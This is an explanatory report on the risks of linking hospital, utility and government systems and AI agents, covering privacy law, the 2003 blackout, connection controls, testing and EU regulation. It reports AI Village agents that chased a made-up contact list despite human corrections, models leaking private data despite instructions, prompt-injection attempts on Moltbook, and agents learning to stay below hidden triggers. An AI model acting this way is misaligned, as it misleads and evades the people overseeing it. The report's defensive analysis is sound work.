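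HHS estimated that the proposal would cost the industry about $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each later year, according to Mondaq. The American Hospital Association wanted the requirements to be voluntary. TechTarget's *OCR director defends HIPAA updates* reports that more than 100 hospital systems, other providers and industry associations asked HHS in December 2025 to withdraw the proposal. Paula Stannard, who heads the HHS office responsible for the rule, replied to complaints about cost that doing nothing is also very expensive. She said her office had not decided which of the changes, if any, to adopt.

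HHS has since moved the target for a final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified it as a long-term action, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) notes that HHS gave no reason and that the new date is only an estimate. The existing Security Rule still requires American hospitals to protect patient data. Segmentation is one way to do this, but the rule does not explicitly require it.

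### Purpose limitation and matching agreements

Privacy law is a more important reason to keep systems apart in government departments than in utilities, because departments hold records on almost everyone and have fewer machines that could injure someone.

Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not process it in ways incompatible with them, a principle called purpose limitation. Suppose the welfare department in the hypothetical city keeps a register of people who use oxygen at home so that it can help them with their electricity bills, and the utility asks for their addresses so that it can spare them from power cuts. The department would have to consider how closely the two purposes are related, what people expected when they registered, how sensitive the data is, how sharing it could affect them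 and what safeguards there are. It would also need a specific legal ground for passing on health data. Protecting people from power cuts has a reasonable chance of qualifying, but checking the register for benefit fraud would be much harder to justify without a law that allowed it.

Purpose limitation applies only to personal data. In the loop between the city's two forecasting tools, the hospital sends a percentage and the utility sends a list of districts. Neither identifies anyone, so the GDPR would not have prevented the connection that made the list of power cuts change every hour.

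American law has more detailed rules for computer matching, in which federal agencies compare sets of records to check who is eligible for a benefit or to recover overpayments. Congress added these rules to the Privacy Act in 1988. Before a match begins, the agencies must sign a written agreement that states its purpose, its legal authority, the records involved, the expected savings, and how they will protect and eventually destroy the data. A board within each agency reviews the agreement. It lasts at most 18 months and can be extended by one year, so the agencies have to reconsider the connection periodically.

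The law also limits what an agency can do with the result. With some exceptions, the agency must verify the information independently before it cuts or stops a payment, and then give the person notice and time to respond, usually 30 days. An honest check would probably have exposed the false debts in Australia's Robodebt scheme. The check protects people only if it uses a source independent of the records that produced the match. In Perrow's terms, the delay loosens the coupling, because a wrong match cannot immediately cause someone to miss a rent payment.

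### What the Dutch court objected to in SyRI

The most detailed ruling on linked government records came from the Hague District Court (2020), which struck down the rules for SyRI, the system that Dutch authorities used to look for welfare and tax fraud in poor neighbourhoods. For each project, several public bodies supplied data from their own files. A central agency replaced names with codes, linked the files and compared them with a risk model. The model gave points for each warning sign, with more points for rarer ones, and anyone whose total reached a cut-off became a potential hit. Inspectorate staff then decoded those cases, removed errors and decided whom to report to the participating bodies.

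Linking the files could flag someone whom no single body would have noticed. Suppose a discrepancy in the tax records earns four points, one in the housing records earns three, and the cut-off is six. Either file alone would leave the person below the cut-off, but together they add up to seven. (The numbers are invented, because the real ones were secret.)

The court objected mainly to SyRI's secrecy. The government would not disclose the model, the warning signs or the data used in a particular project, because it feared people would adapt their behaviour. It had no duty to tell people that it had processed their data or that a risk report about them existed, even though a report could stay on file for two years. The court could not see how anyone could contest such a report. It also found a risk that SyRI would make biased connections, for example with low income or an immigrant background,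 and outsiders could not check whether the safeguards were adequate. The court did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone.

The court also objected to how the authorities decided which data to link. The law allowed 17 categories of data, and the court found it hard to imagine any personal data they left out. Each participating body judged for itself whether the project needed the files it held. An advisory group looked at the plans, but its advice was not binding and its members came from bodies with an interest in catching fraud. Nobody independent considered all the linked files together before a project began. The court rejected the government's argument that the separate reviews amounted to a comprehensive one. Rushby made much the same point about testing components.

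It is unclear how much AI SyRI used. The government described it as a simple decision tree that compared existing facts. The court said it could not verify this, but accepted that SyRI was not using deep learning at the time, although the law would have allowed it.

The judgment does not forbid departments to link records. The court accepted that fighting fraud was important enough to justify some intrusion, and that risk profiles can be lawful. It left in place a separate clause that lets public bodies exchange data to fight fraud. The court based its decision on the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, which it interpreted with the help of the GDPR's principles, and did not decide whether SyRI broke the GDPR. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the groups that brought the case.

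### Health records that travel

Keeping systems apart can also harm people. A doctor who cannot see that an unconscious patient takes blood thinners may choose the wrong treatment, and a disabled person may wait months for a benefit because another organisation holds the medical evidence. Governments are therefore spending heavily to make health records easier to share.

The main American effort is TEFCA, a national framework for exchanging health records. ASTP/ONC's *Data Liquidity, Affordability, and Access*, from the federal office for health technology, traces it to a 2016 law and describes it as a network of networks. A hospital joins one of several approved networks, which can pass its request for a patient's records to the others under common rules. In June 2026, HHS's *ONC Strengthens TEFCA One Billion Health Records Exchanged* announced that the number of records exchanged had grown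 from 10 million to over a billion in less than a year. This figure doesn't measure whether patients got better care. HHS also announced a new contract to check that participants follow the rules.

The TEFCA network now connects hospitals with the Social Security Administration, which decides on and pays disability benefits. The agency worked with the technology office, ASTP/ONC, on how to use the network for its decisions before joining, according to that office's *TEFCA Updates* (2026). Hospitals that use Epic's records software were the first to send the agency records through the network. Health IT Answers' *Sharing Health Data Update May 2026* (2026) claims that electronic exchange makes decisions "typically up to 50% faster", which is the best case rather than the average.

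HHS has also relaxed the rules on disclosure. On 16 November 2026 it issued a final HIPAA Privacy Rule that expressly lets hospitals share patient information with social services agencies to coordinate an individual's care, without the patient's authorisation. According to National Law Review's *HHS Issues Long-Awaited HIPAA Privacy Rule Updates to Enhance Coordination of Care* (2026), the rule is expected to take effect in January 2027, with compliance due that July. HHS finished this rule before the one that would require segmentation, so some hospitals may add connections before they have divided their networks. The two rules are compatible, since a hospital can send a record to a caseworker and still keep its pumps and tills on separate networks.

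The European Health Data Space, a European Union law in force since March 2025, has similar aims but a slower timetable. Member states must be able to exchange patient summaries and electronic prescriptions across borders by March 2029, and scans, test results and discharge reports by March 2031. Separate rules cover the use of health data for research and policymaking. A researcher, or a company that wants to train an AI model, must get a permit from a public body, work with the data inside a secure computing environment, and take out only anonymous results. The law forbids using this data to make decisions that harm individuals, such as raising someone's insurance premium.

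A hospital and a welfare department can exchange records through such networks without connecting their AI systems. If a caseworker reads a medical record before deciding on a claim, she has a chance to catch a mistake in it. If software reads the record and stops a payment, the hospital's system directly affects the department's, and an error in an AI-drafted clinical note could leave someone without income. The same permission to send the record might cover both uses.

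### The order on information silos

*Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos* (Trump, 2025), an order issued on 20 March 2025, requires federal agencies to remove barriers between their records. Agency heads must give officials whom they or the president choose prompt access to all unclassified records, and to software and IT systems, to find waste, fraud and abuse. Agency heads had 30 days to withdraw or change internal guidance that stood in the way. The order also calls for unrestricted access to data from state programmes that receive federal money, even if an outside company stores it.

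The case for Trump's executive order on information silos is that agencies that cannot see each other's files duplicate work and pay people who are not entitled to the money. Matching death records with pension payments, for example, is a sensible way to stop paying people who have died. *Pitfalls of Trump's Info Silo Executive Order Compromise Privacy*, from POGO, a watchdog group that monitors the federal government, argues that the order disregards good data security and helps the government deport people at the expense of privacy. POGO objects partly because people who gave information to get health care or pay their taxes did not expect immigration officers to use it.

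Most of the order's requirements apply only as far as existing law allows, so it doesn't repeal the Privacy Act or its rules on matching records. It can override earlier presidential orders and internal guidance, some of which may have been the main practical barrier. A bill to write the order into law, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 6749* (2025), went to a committee in December 2025.

The best-known lawsuits target access by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting unit that Trump set up in January 2025, rather than the order itself. Bloomberg Government's *Full 4th Cir. to Review Bar on DOGE Social Security Access* (2025) describes one in which a public employees' union and other groups argued that DOGE's unrestricted access to Social Security data violated the Privacy Act and the law on how agencies make decisions. A federal judge restricted the access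 while the case continued, but the Supreme Court let it resume. On 10 April 2026 the full Fourth Circuit appeals court cancelled the restrictions. It found that the groups had not shown they were likely to suffer irreparable harm without the restrictions, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal* (2026).

That ruling was about temporary protection, so it does not establish that the access was lawful. Government Executive's *Appeals court clears the way for DOGE to access Social Security data* (2026) reports that three months before the ruling, the government conceded in court that people associated with DOGE may have improperly accessed sensitive data at the agency.

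*Federal appeals court gives DOGE access to sensitive data at several agencies* (Sandiford, 2025) reports that the Fourth Circuit also lifted the restrictions on DOGE's access in a parallel case over records at the Treasury, the Education Department and the government's personnel office. The appeals judges thought the lower court was wrong to find that the unions and veterans who sued would probably win. They refused to rehear the case, and *Mandate Issued In Unions' DOGE Data Access Case After Rehearing Denied* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that it returned to the lower court in May 2026.

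The order does not mention AI or distinguish access to data from access to software, although the two carry different risks. An official who can read two agencies' records could misuse or leak them. If the official can change the agencies' software, they could also make one agency's software act automatically on the other's output, and the order contains nothing about testing such a link.

### Agents inside software that operators already use

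A hospital or government department can acquire an agent without planning a connection, because suppliers are building agents into products it already has. In August 2025 Epic announced AI assistants for clinicians, patients and billing staff, with more functions to follow in 2026. The next month the US government and Microsoft agreed that many federal agencies could use Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, free for up to a year. Copilot can work with an official's email and documents, and agencies can use it to build agents. It is not publicly known how often hospitals and departments let such agents act without approval.

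An AI agent built into an organisation's software is already inside most of the barriers between systems. Network segmentation does little to restrain an agent in the records software, because the agent already has access to the records. A matching agreement covers a planned comparison of two sets of files, but an office agent that finds a tax letter and a benefit claim in the same mailbox may compare them without anyone having planned it. The law may still forbid what the agent does with the result, but officials cannot apply the law unless they know about the comparison.

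Suppose a hospital's AI agent drafts an email to the welfare department saying that a patient will go home on Friday and needs a carer. A nurse approves the email, and the hospital is allowed to share the information. At the department, an official's AI agent reads the email, updates the patient's file and cancels a hospital allowance from Friday. On Thursday the patient gets worse and stays in hospital. The hospital's agent corrects the discharge date in its own records, but nobody asks it to email the department again.

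## Connecting systems under limits: benefits, controls and responsibility

An operator that refuses a connection also gives up the information it would have received through it. On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, the people running part of Ohio's power grid did not know their lines were failing, and the organisation that should have warned them lacked data from a neighbouring area. By that evening, large parts of the north-eastern United States and Ontario had no electricity.

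### The North American blackout of 2003

The blackout of August 14, 2003, hit an area with an estimated 50 million people, and parts of the United States went without power for two days, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003). The task force published its final report, *August 14th Blackout*, in April 2004.

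That report traces the start of the blackout to FirstEnergy, which ran the grid in northern Ohio. Shortly after 14:14, the program that raised alarms in its control room stalled. The operators did not notice, because nothing was set up to warn them if the alarms failed. At 14:41 the main server failed and passed its work, including the stalled program, to a backup, which failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server and thought they had solved the problem, but did not check with the control room that the alarms were working.

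Just before 15:05, the grid could still withstand any one of more than 800 possible failures. Over the next 36 minutes, three major lines touched overgrown trees and shut down, and FirstEnergy's operators received no alarm for any of them.

The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which oversaw reliability across the region, should have been able to warn them. It had a program that combined measurements into a consistent picture of the grid, and it needed that picture to work out what would happen if another line failed. But a line in a neighbouring coordinator's area, in southern Ohio, had shut down at 14:02, and nobody had linked its status to MISO's program. The program still counted the line as working, so its results did not match the measurements and were useless. An analyst had also turned off the program's automatic runs while fixing an earlier problem, and went to lunch without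 turning them back on.

MISO's staff discovered the analyst's mistake at about 14:40. If the program had received the line's status automatically, it would probably have worked from then on. After FirstEnergy lost its first major line at 15:05, about an hour before the cascade began, the program could have shown that certain further failures would overload other lines. Instead, MISO didn't have it fully working again until 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade.

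This is a strong argument for sharing data, but the blackout also shows why data alone may not help. After FirstEnergy's alarms failed, its computers kept sending accurate readings to MISO and to a neighbouring company, American Electric Power. American Electric Power phoned at 14:32 to ask about a line that had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy's operator dismissed the information because his own system showed nothing wrong. MISO also received signals from FirstEnergy's circuit breakers, but its staff had to look up which line each signal belonged to, and they missed the signals. None of these systems used AI.

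### Benefits in ordinary use

Connections can also be useful when nothing has gone wrong. In 2016 Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore opened a command centre that combines data from more than a dozen of its computer systems. The hospital reported that it could send an ambulance for a patient at another hospital about an hour sooner, and that emergency patients got a bed about 30% faster. But the hospital compared its own results before and after the change, and it also moved staff from several departments into one room, so the linked data may account for only part of the improvement.

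In the winter of 2022–23, Britain's grid operator paid people to use less electricity at busy times. About 1.6 million homes and businesses took part, saving around 3,300 MWh over 22 events. Many got a message and switched things off by hand. A 2025 trial in Phoenix, Arizona, was closer to a link between automated systems. Software from Emerald AI cut the power use of a cluster of 256 AI chips by 25% for three hours when demand on the grid was high. The trial covered only one cluster, and the company sells the software.

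Simulations of connected power grids also suggest that a few links can make large cascades less frequent. The amount and type of connection matter. For example, Québec exchanges electricity with most of its neighbours through direct-current links, and the 2003 blackout largely spared it. Sudden disturbances cross these links less easily than they cross ordinary lines, but the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force notes that the links cannot provide instant help if a power station unexpectedly fails.

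### Six controls on one connection

In the hypothetical city, the utility's tool again forecasts 51 MW for the hospital's district at 18:00, 1 MW more than the transformer can carry. Suppose the tool could send the hospital's energy software a request to use 1 MW less for two hours. The hospital normally draws 4 MW, and its engineers have calculated that it can manage on 3 MW for that long by postponing the laundry, pausing car chargers and using a battery. If each home in the district uses about 1 kW at that time, the hospital's reduction could prevent a power cut to roughly 1,000 homes.

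The table lists several controls the two operators could use to limit this connection, from the one that restricts ordinary use most to the one that restricts it least. The order depends partly on the settings.

| Control | Rule for this connection | Failure it stops | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way data | The utility sends requests, and the hospital cannot reply | A fault or intruder at the hospital reaches the utility through the link | The dispatcher does not know whether the hospital will comply |
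| Fixed message format | A request contains only an amount, a start time and an end time | The software misreads free text or follows instructions hidden in it | Neither side can explain an unusual situation |
| Rate limit | At most two requests a day, each for up to 1 MW and two hours | Requests change rapidly, or an attacker sends a flood of them | The utility cannot ask for more if the forecast gets worse |
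| Human approval | The hospital's duty engineer accepts or rejects each request | The hospital obeys a valid request that would be dangerous that evening | Several minutes and an engineer's attention |
| Automatic disconnection | The link shuts off if the hospital's draw falls below 2.8 MW | A fault does harm faster than people can react | The grid may lose the reduction when it needs it most |
| Fallback that works alone | Each operator can manage the evening without the link | Losing the link causes a second failure | Spare capacity and regular practice |

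An operator would not use every control on every connection. For example, a one-way link cannot carry the engineer's answer back to the utility.

One-way transfer protects a utility's control system from intruders, but it would not prevent a loop here, because the hospital's response also changes the load that the utility measures on the power line. When the hospital reduces its load, the district needs only 50 MW. The utility's tool detects that the overload has ended and withdraws its request, the hospital restarts the laundry, and the district needs 51 MW again. A request with a fixed end time would prevent this cycle.

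Reid and colleagues rank fixed formats among the most effective measures available. They cite a study by Cemri and colleagues that attributed about a third of failures in multi-agent systems to poor coordination between agents, such as one withholding information or not asking for clarification. They also cite tests by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which language models that summarised meetings revealed private information in roughly 40% of cases, despite instructions not to. The tests date from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may do better, but a form with no field for patients' names would make such a leak less likely with any model.

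But two systems can use the same form and interpret it differently. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer's agent orders 18 bags of coffee for 7 March and the supplier's agent reads this as 18 crates for 3 July. In the city, the utility might enter "1 MW" to mean that the hospital should reduce its load *by* 1 MW, and the hospital's software might reduce it from 4 MW *to* 1 MW. That would cut 3 MW, perhaps including the power for the operating theatres. The hospital's software could guard against this by first sending back its interpretation ("from 4 MW to 3 MW, 18:00 to 20:00") and waiting for the utility to confirm it.

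The rate limit restricts the harm, because even an attacker who took over the utility's tool could demand only 4 MWh a day, in amounts the hospital's engineers have already judged safe. Reid and colleagues also suggest compulsory delays between an agent's decision and its effect, which they expect to calm feedback loops and give people time to respond. Delays do give people time, but they can make some loops less stable because each side then reacts to older information. Engineers would have to calculate or test how a delay affects stability before adding it.

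Waiting for human approval does little harm here because the request arrives nearly two hours before the hospital has to act. If a transformer failed without warning, a ten-minute wait might be far too long. Sharma and Pursiainen expect operators to switch between levels of supervision as conditions change. They also describe people setting goals and limits in advance, with AI working only within them. The hospital's managers would be doing this when they set the 1 MW limit. The Five Eyes agencies advise keeping agents to low-risk tasks. If the two tools were agents, this advice would probably allow them to reschedule the laundry but not to adjust the ward ventilation.

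Approval can also go out of date. Reid and colleagues describe a company that authorises an agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Similarly, the duty engineer might approve a request at 16:10, and a serious road accident might fill the operating theatres at 17:30. The hospital's software should check again at 18:00 that the approval still stands.

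The hospital can test the engineer as well as the software by planting false requests among the real ones. If he rejects 14 of 20 planted requests, the hospital can estimate that his review catches about 70% of mistakes of the kinds it planted.

The engineer also needs the power to stop the software, because correcting it may not be enough. In mid-2025, four agents in the AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents share a digital workspace, spent four days looking for a list of 93 contacts that one of them had made up. Another agent had created an empty file with the list's name, and every agent that came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real. People repeatedly told the agents that the list did not exist, but the search ended only when a human stopped it. The error spread even though the agents ran on models from different companies.

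Automatic disconnection works without anyone's attention but can cause trouble if many sites use the same trigger. If 100 hospitals and factories each provide 1 MW and all disconnect at once, the grid suddenly has to supply another 100 MW. Germany's solar installations once posed a similar danger. Operators could give each site a slightly different trigger, or slow the requests down before stopping them.

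Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the exact triggers secret when several agents share a resource, so that the agents cannot learn to stay just below them. This makes less sense for a hospital, whose engineers need to know when the connection will cut out.

FirstEnergy's backup server took over the same stalled program and then failed too, so it was not an independent fallback. The hospital would be safer with a simple fixed schedule for its equipment than with a second copy of the energy software. The utility could fall back on moving 1 MW to another substation, if that substation has spare capacity. The connection would then save the utility less money, because the utility could not count on the hospital's flexibility to justify building less.

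### What testing can and cannot settle

The city has only three tools, but suppose that a region's hospitals, utilities and government departments run 20 systems that could affect one another:

pairs: 20 × 19 / 2 = 190

groups of three: 20 × 19 × 18 / 6 = 1,140

Each system belongs to 19 of the pairs and 171 of the groups of three, so an update to any one of them casts doubt on 190 earlier results. If each system is updated monthly, there are 240 updates a year, and keeping every result current would require 45,600 new tests. Testing larger groups would add many more.

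Operators can reduce this number by testing only pairs of systems that are connected. If 30 of the 190 pairs are, the task becomes more manageable. But a list of connections may leave out shared suppliers and physical dependence, and it would not have included MISO's missing line.

In a joint simulation, the operators run copies of their systems together and cause trouble on purpose. They might delay the utility's request by an hour, send the hospital two contradictory requests or switch off one of the tools, then see whether the rest contain the fault, amplify it or recover. This is a good way to find frequent problems, but it is much less useful for showing that rare failures will not happen. If a simulation runs *n* times without a failure, there is a simple estimate of how common failures could still be:

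highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / n (with 95% confidence)

After 300 simulated evenings without a problem, the true rate of problems could still be 1%, or three to four evenings a year. The operators would need about 3,000 clean runs to lower that estimate to one in 1,000. The estimate also assumes that the simulated evenings are independent and resemble real ones. Reid and colleagues think simulations of language-model agents differ widely from actual use, because the agents adapt to one another and the same starting point can lead to different outcomes.

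An operator may not even have access to the other side's system. The hospital could write its own imitation of the utility's tool, but the test would then depend on the hospital's assumptions about the tool, which may be wrong. The two operators would get better evidence if they agreed to test together in a shared environment.

The operators could also connect their systems in stages. They might first run the link in shadow mode, in which the software records the requests it would make but nobody acts on them. Next, staff could receive the requests as advice. The hospital could then respond automatically to small requests, and finally to full-sized ones. Because this approach uses real data and real staff, it can reveal mistakes that no programmer thought to simulate, such as confusing the two meanings of "1 MW".

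Each stage can still give false reassurance. Shadow mode would not have exposed the list that changed every hour, because the hospital's call would never have altered the list. Small trials can miss problems that depend on scale. A trial with 100 of the homes that respond to electricity prices would not have revealed the swings among 600. A trial from March to June provides little evidence of how the systems would behave in an August heatwave.

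Staging offers a practical way to deal with updates. The hospital and the utility could agree to warn each other of significant changes and to return to shadow mode or smaller requests for a while after each one. Neither can do this if its supplier updates the software without notice.

### Three tiers of governance

Such agreements work only if someone can make and enforce them. Reid and colleagues divide systems of interacting agents into three tiers by how much governance the agents' owners share.

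| Tier | Who can act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation, on every agent in the system | A hospital's own agents arrange a discharge |
| Federated governance | Each organisation on its own agents, and a shared framework on what passes between them | A hospital's agent and a utility's agent negotiate under a signed agreement |
| Open environments | Each organisation on its own agents only, though it can adopt voluntary standards | A citizen's agent submits a claim to a welfare department |

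This scheme does not cover the city's forecasting tools because they are not agents, but asking who has authority over both ends of a connection is just as useful for them.

Under singular governance, a hospital can apply any of the six controls on its own authority, though it may depend on suppliers for the details, particularly if it bought the software and cannot see how it works. Reid and colleagues treat any unit with its own authority, even a team, as a separate organisation for this purpose, so two departments in the same hospital that buy and manage their own agents may need an agreement with each other.

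A connection between a hospital and a utility belongs in the federated tier if the two have agreed on rules for it. Reid and colleagues compare this arrangement to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries follow a common framework. The hospital and the utility would need to agree on what the terms mean and how to test the link, report incidents and settle disputes. They would also need shared technology, such as a log that both trust and a way to verify which agent sent a message. TEFCA, the American network for health records, has such common rules, though it was built to exchange records rather than to govern agents.

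Without an agreement, the same connection is effectively in the open tier, where Reid and colleagues advise operators to assume that any agent they meet may be hostile. They cite Riegler and Gautam, who counted 506 attempted prompt injections in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. An organisation can give its agent very few tools and a narrow task. It can also let a more capable agent deal only with others that follow the same voluntary standards, but this requires identity registers and reputation systems, which are largely immature.

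Public services can end up in the open tier by accident. A welfare department may design a claims assistant for people, some of whom then send their own AI agents to use it. The department has added no connection and may not notice that agents are using the assistant. OpenAI's agent was also in the open tier when it reached the Medicare portal, because it had no agreement with the agency that ran the portal.

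The framework organises the problem but is not evidence that the controls work. Reid and colleagues describe their list as a selection and leave each organisation to decide which controls are worth the cost.

### Who answers for the joint system

In 2003 MISO was responsible for reliability in an area that included FirstEnergy, but FirstEnergy had not signed the agreement that would have given MISO authority over it. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that MISO should still have told FirstEnergy to restore a safe margin. MISO and the neighbouring coordinator also had no joint procedure for when one of them noticed a problem in the other's area first. The industry's reliability standards were voluntary at the time, and two years later Congress passed a law to make them enforceable.

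A hospital and a utility could have the same problem on a smaller scale. Each answers for its own tool, and unless their agreement names someone, nobody may have the authority to change or switch off the combined system. Reid and colleagues point out that it can also be hard to establish afterwards what went wrong. Records may be incomplete or split between the two organisations, and even complete records may not show which step mattered. Several reasonable actions may also have caused the harm together, with no single decisive step.

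The list of power cuts that changed every hour falls into the last group, and better records would not identify a culprit. The hospital and the utility would have to accept joint responsibility for it, ideally before they connect the tools. Their contract could name one person authorized to disconnect the link at any time, set out how they would share the cost of any damage, and require each to keep a signed record of what its software sent.

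A contract settles matters only between its parties, and a resident injured when her power fails is not one of them. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider how other products could foreseeably affect it, including through a connection. If several companies are liable for the same injury, the victim can claim the full amount from any one of them. This could help the resident if at least one product was defective, but she may struggle to prove a defect if both tools worked as their makers described. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

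### What European law covers

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems individually. It puts most duties on the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer, which uses the system, has fewer duties. The strictest rules for permitted systems apply to a high-risk class that includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. In Sharma and Pursiainen's summary, the duties for this class include documentation, robustness, incident reporting and a design that lets people oversee the system. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

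The city's three tools would probably not all count as high-risk. The utility's tool might if its purpose is to protect the transformer from overload, but it might not if it only forecasts load. The welfare department's tool could, because the high-risk class includes AI that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for benefits. The Act also lists AI that triages emergency patients, and it deals separately with AI in medical devices, but the hospital's bed forecast only predicts total admissions, so it probably would not be high-risk.

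The Act does require the provider of a high-risk system to consider misuse that could foreseeably result from its interaction with other systems, "including other AI systems". The provider must explain such interactions in the technical documentation and make the system as resilient as possible to errors they cause. After the system goes on sale, the provider must also analyse its interaction with other AI systems "where relevant". The maker of the utility's tool might therefore have to study how hospitals respond to the tool's requests.

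These duties apply to only one side of a connection. The Act does not generally require anyone to assess two separately supplied tools together, and the hospital's supplier has no matching duty if its tool is not high-risk. A company that sold both tools as a single product could be the provider of the combination.

An operator can also become a provider by changing what a system is for. If the hospital and the utility let the bed forecast decide which district loses power, they might turn it from an ordinary administrative tool into a high-risk system, and whichever of them made the change would take on the provider's duties. This is probably the best route for applying the Act to a combination that operators assemble themselves, but it might fail if the bed forecast counts as just another input to the utility's system.

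Two other EU laws apply to organisations rather than to individual systems. NIS2, a cybersecurity directive, covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors that include energy and health, as well as central government. These organisations must manage risks to the networks and information systems they use, including risks from their direct suppliers, and give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. Managers can be held liable for failures to comply. NIS2 would require the hospital and the utility to secure the link between their tools. But it defines an incident as something that compromises data or services. A list of power cuts that changes every hour might not count if both tools are working as intended.

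The Critical Entities Resilience Directive pays more attention to how sectors depend on each other. Sharma and Pursiainen list the 11 sectors it covers, which include energy, health and public administration. Governments must assess how a disruption in one sector could affect others, and had until July 2026 to identify the organisations that provide essential services. Within nine months of being notified, each of these organisations must carry out its own assessment, including how far it and other sectors depend on each other.

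However, the directive, which imposes the clearest duty to examine dependence between sectors, does not apply to matters that NIS2 covers, including cybersecurity. A hospital could comply by recording that it needs the utility's electricity and has generators for 48 hours, without mentioning that its own bed forecast helps determine when it will need those generators.
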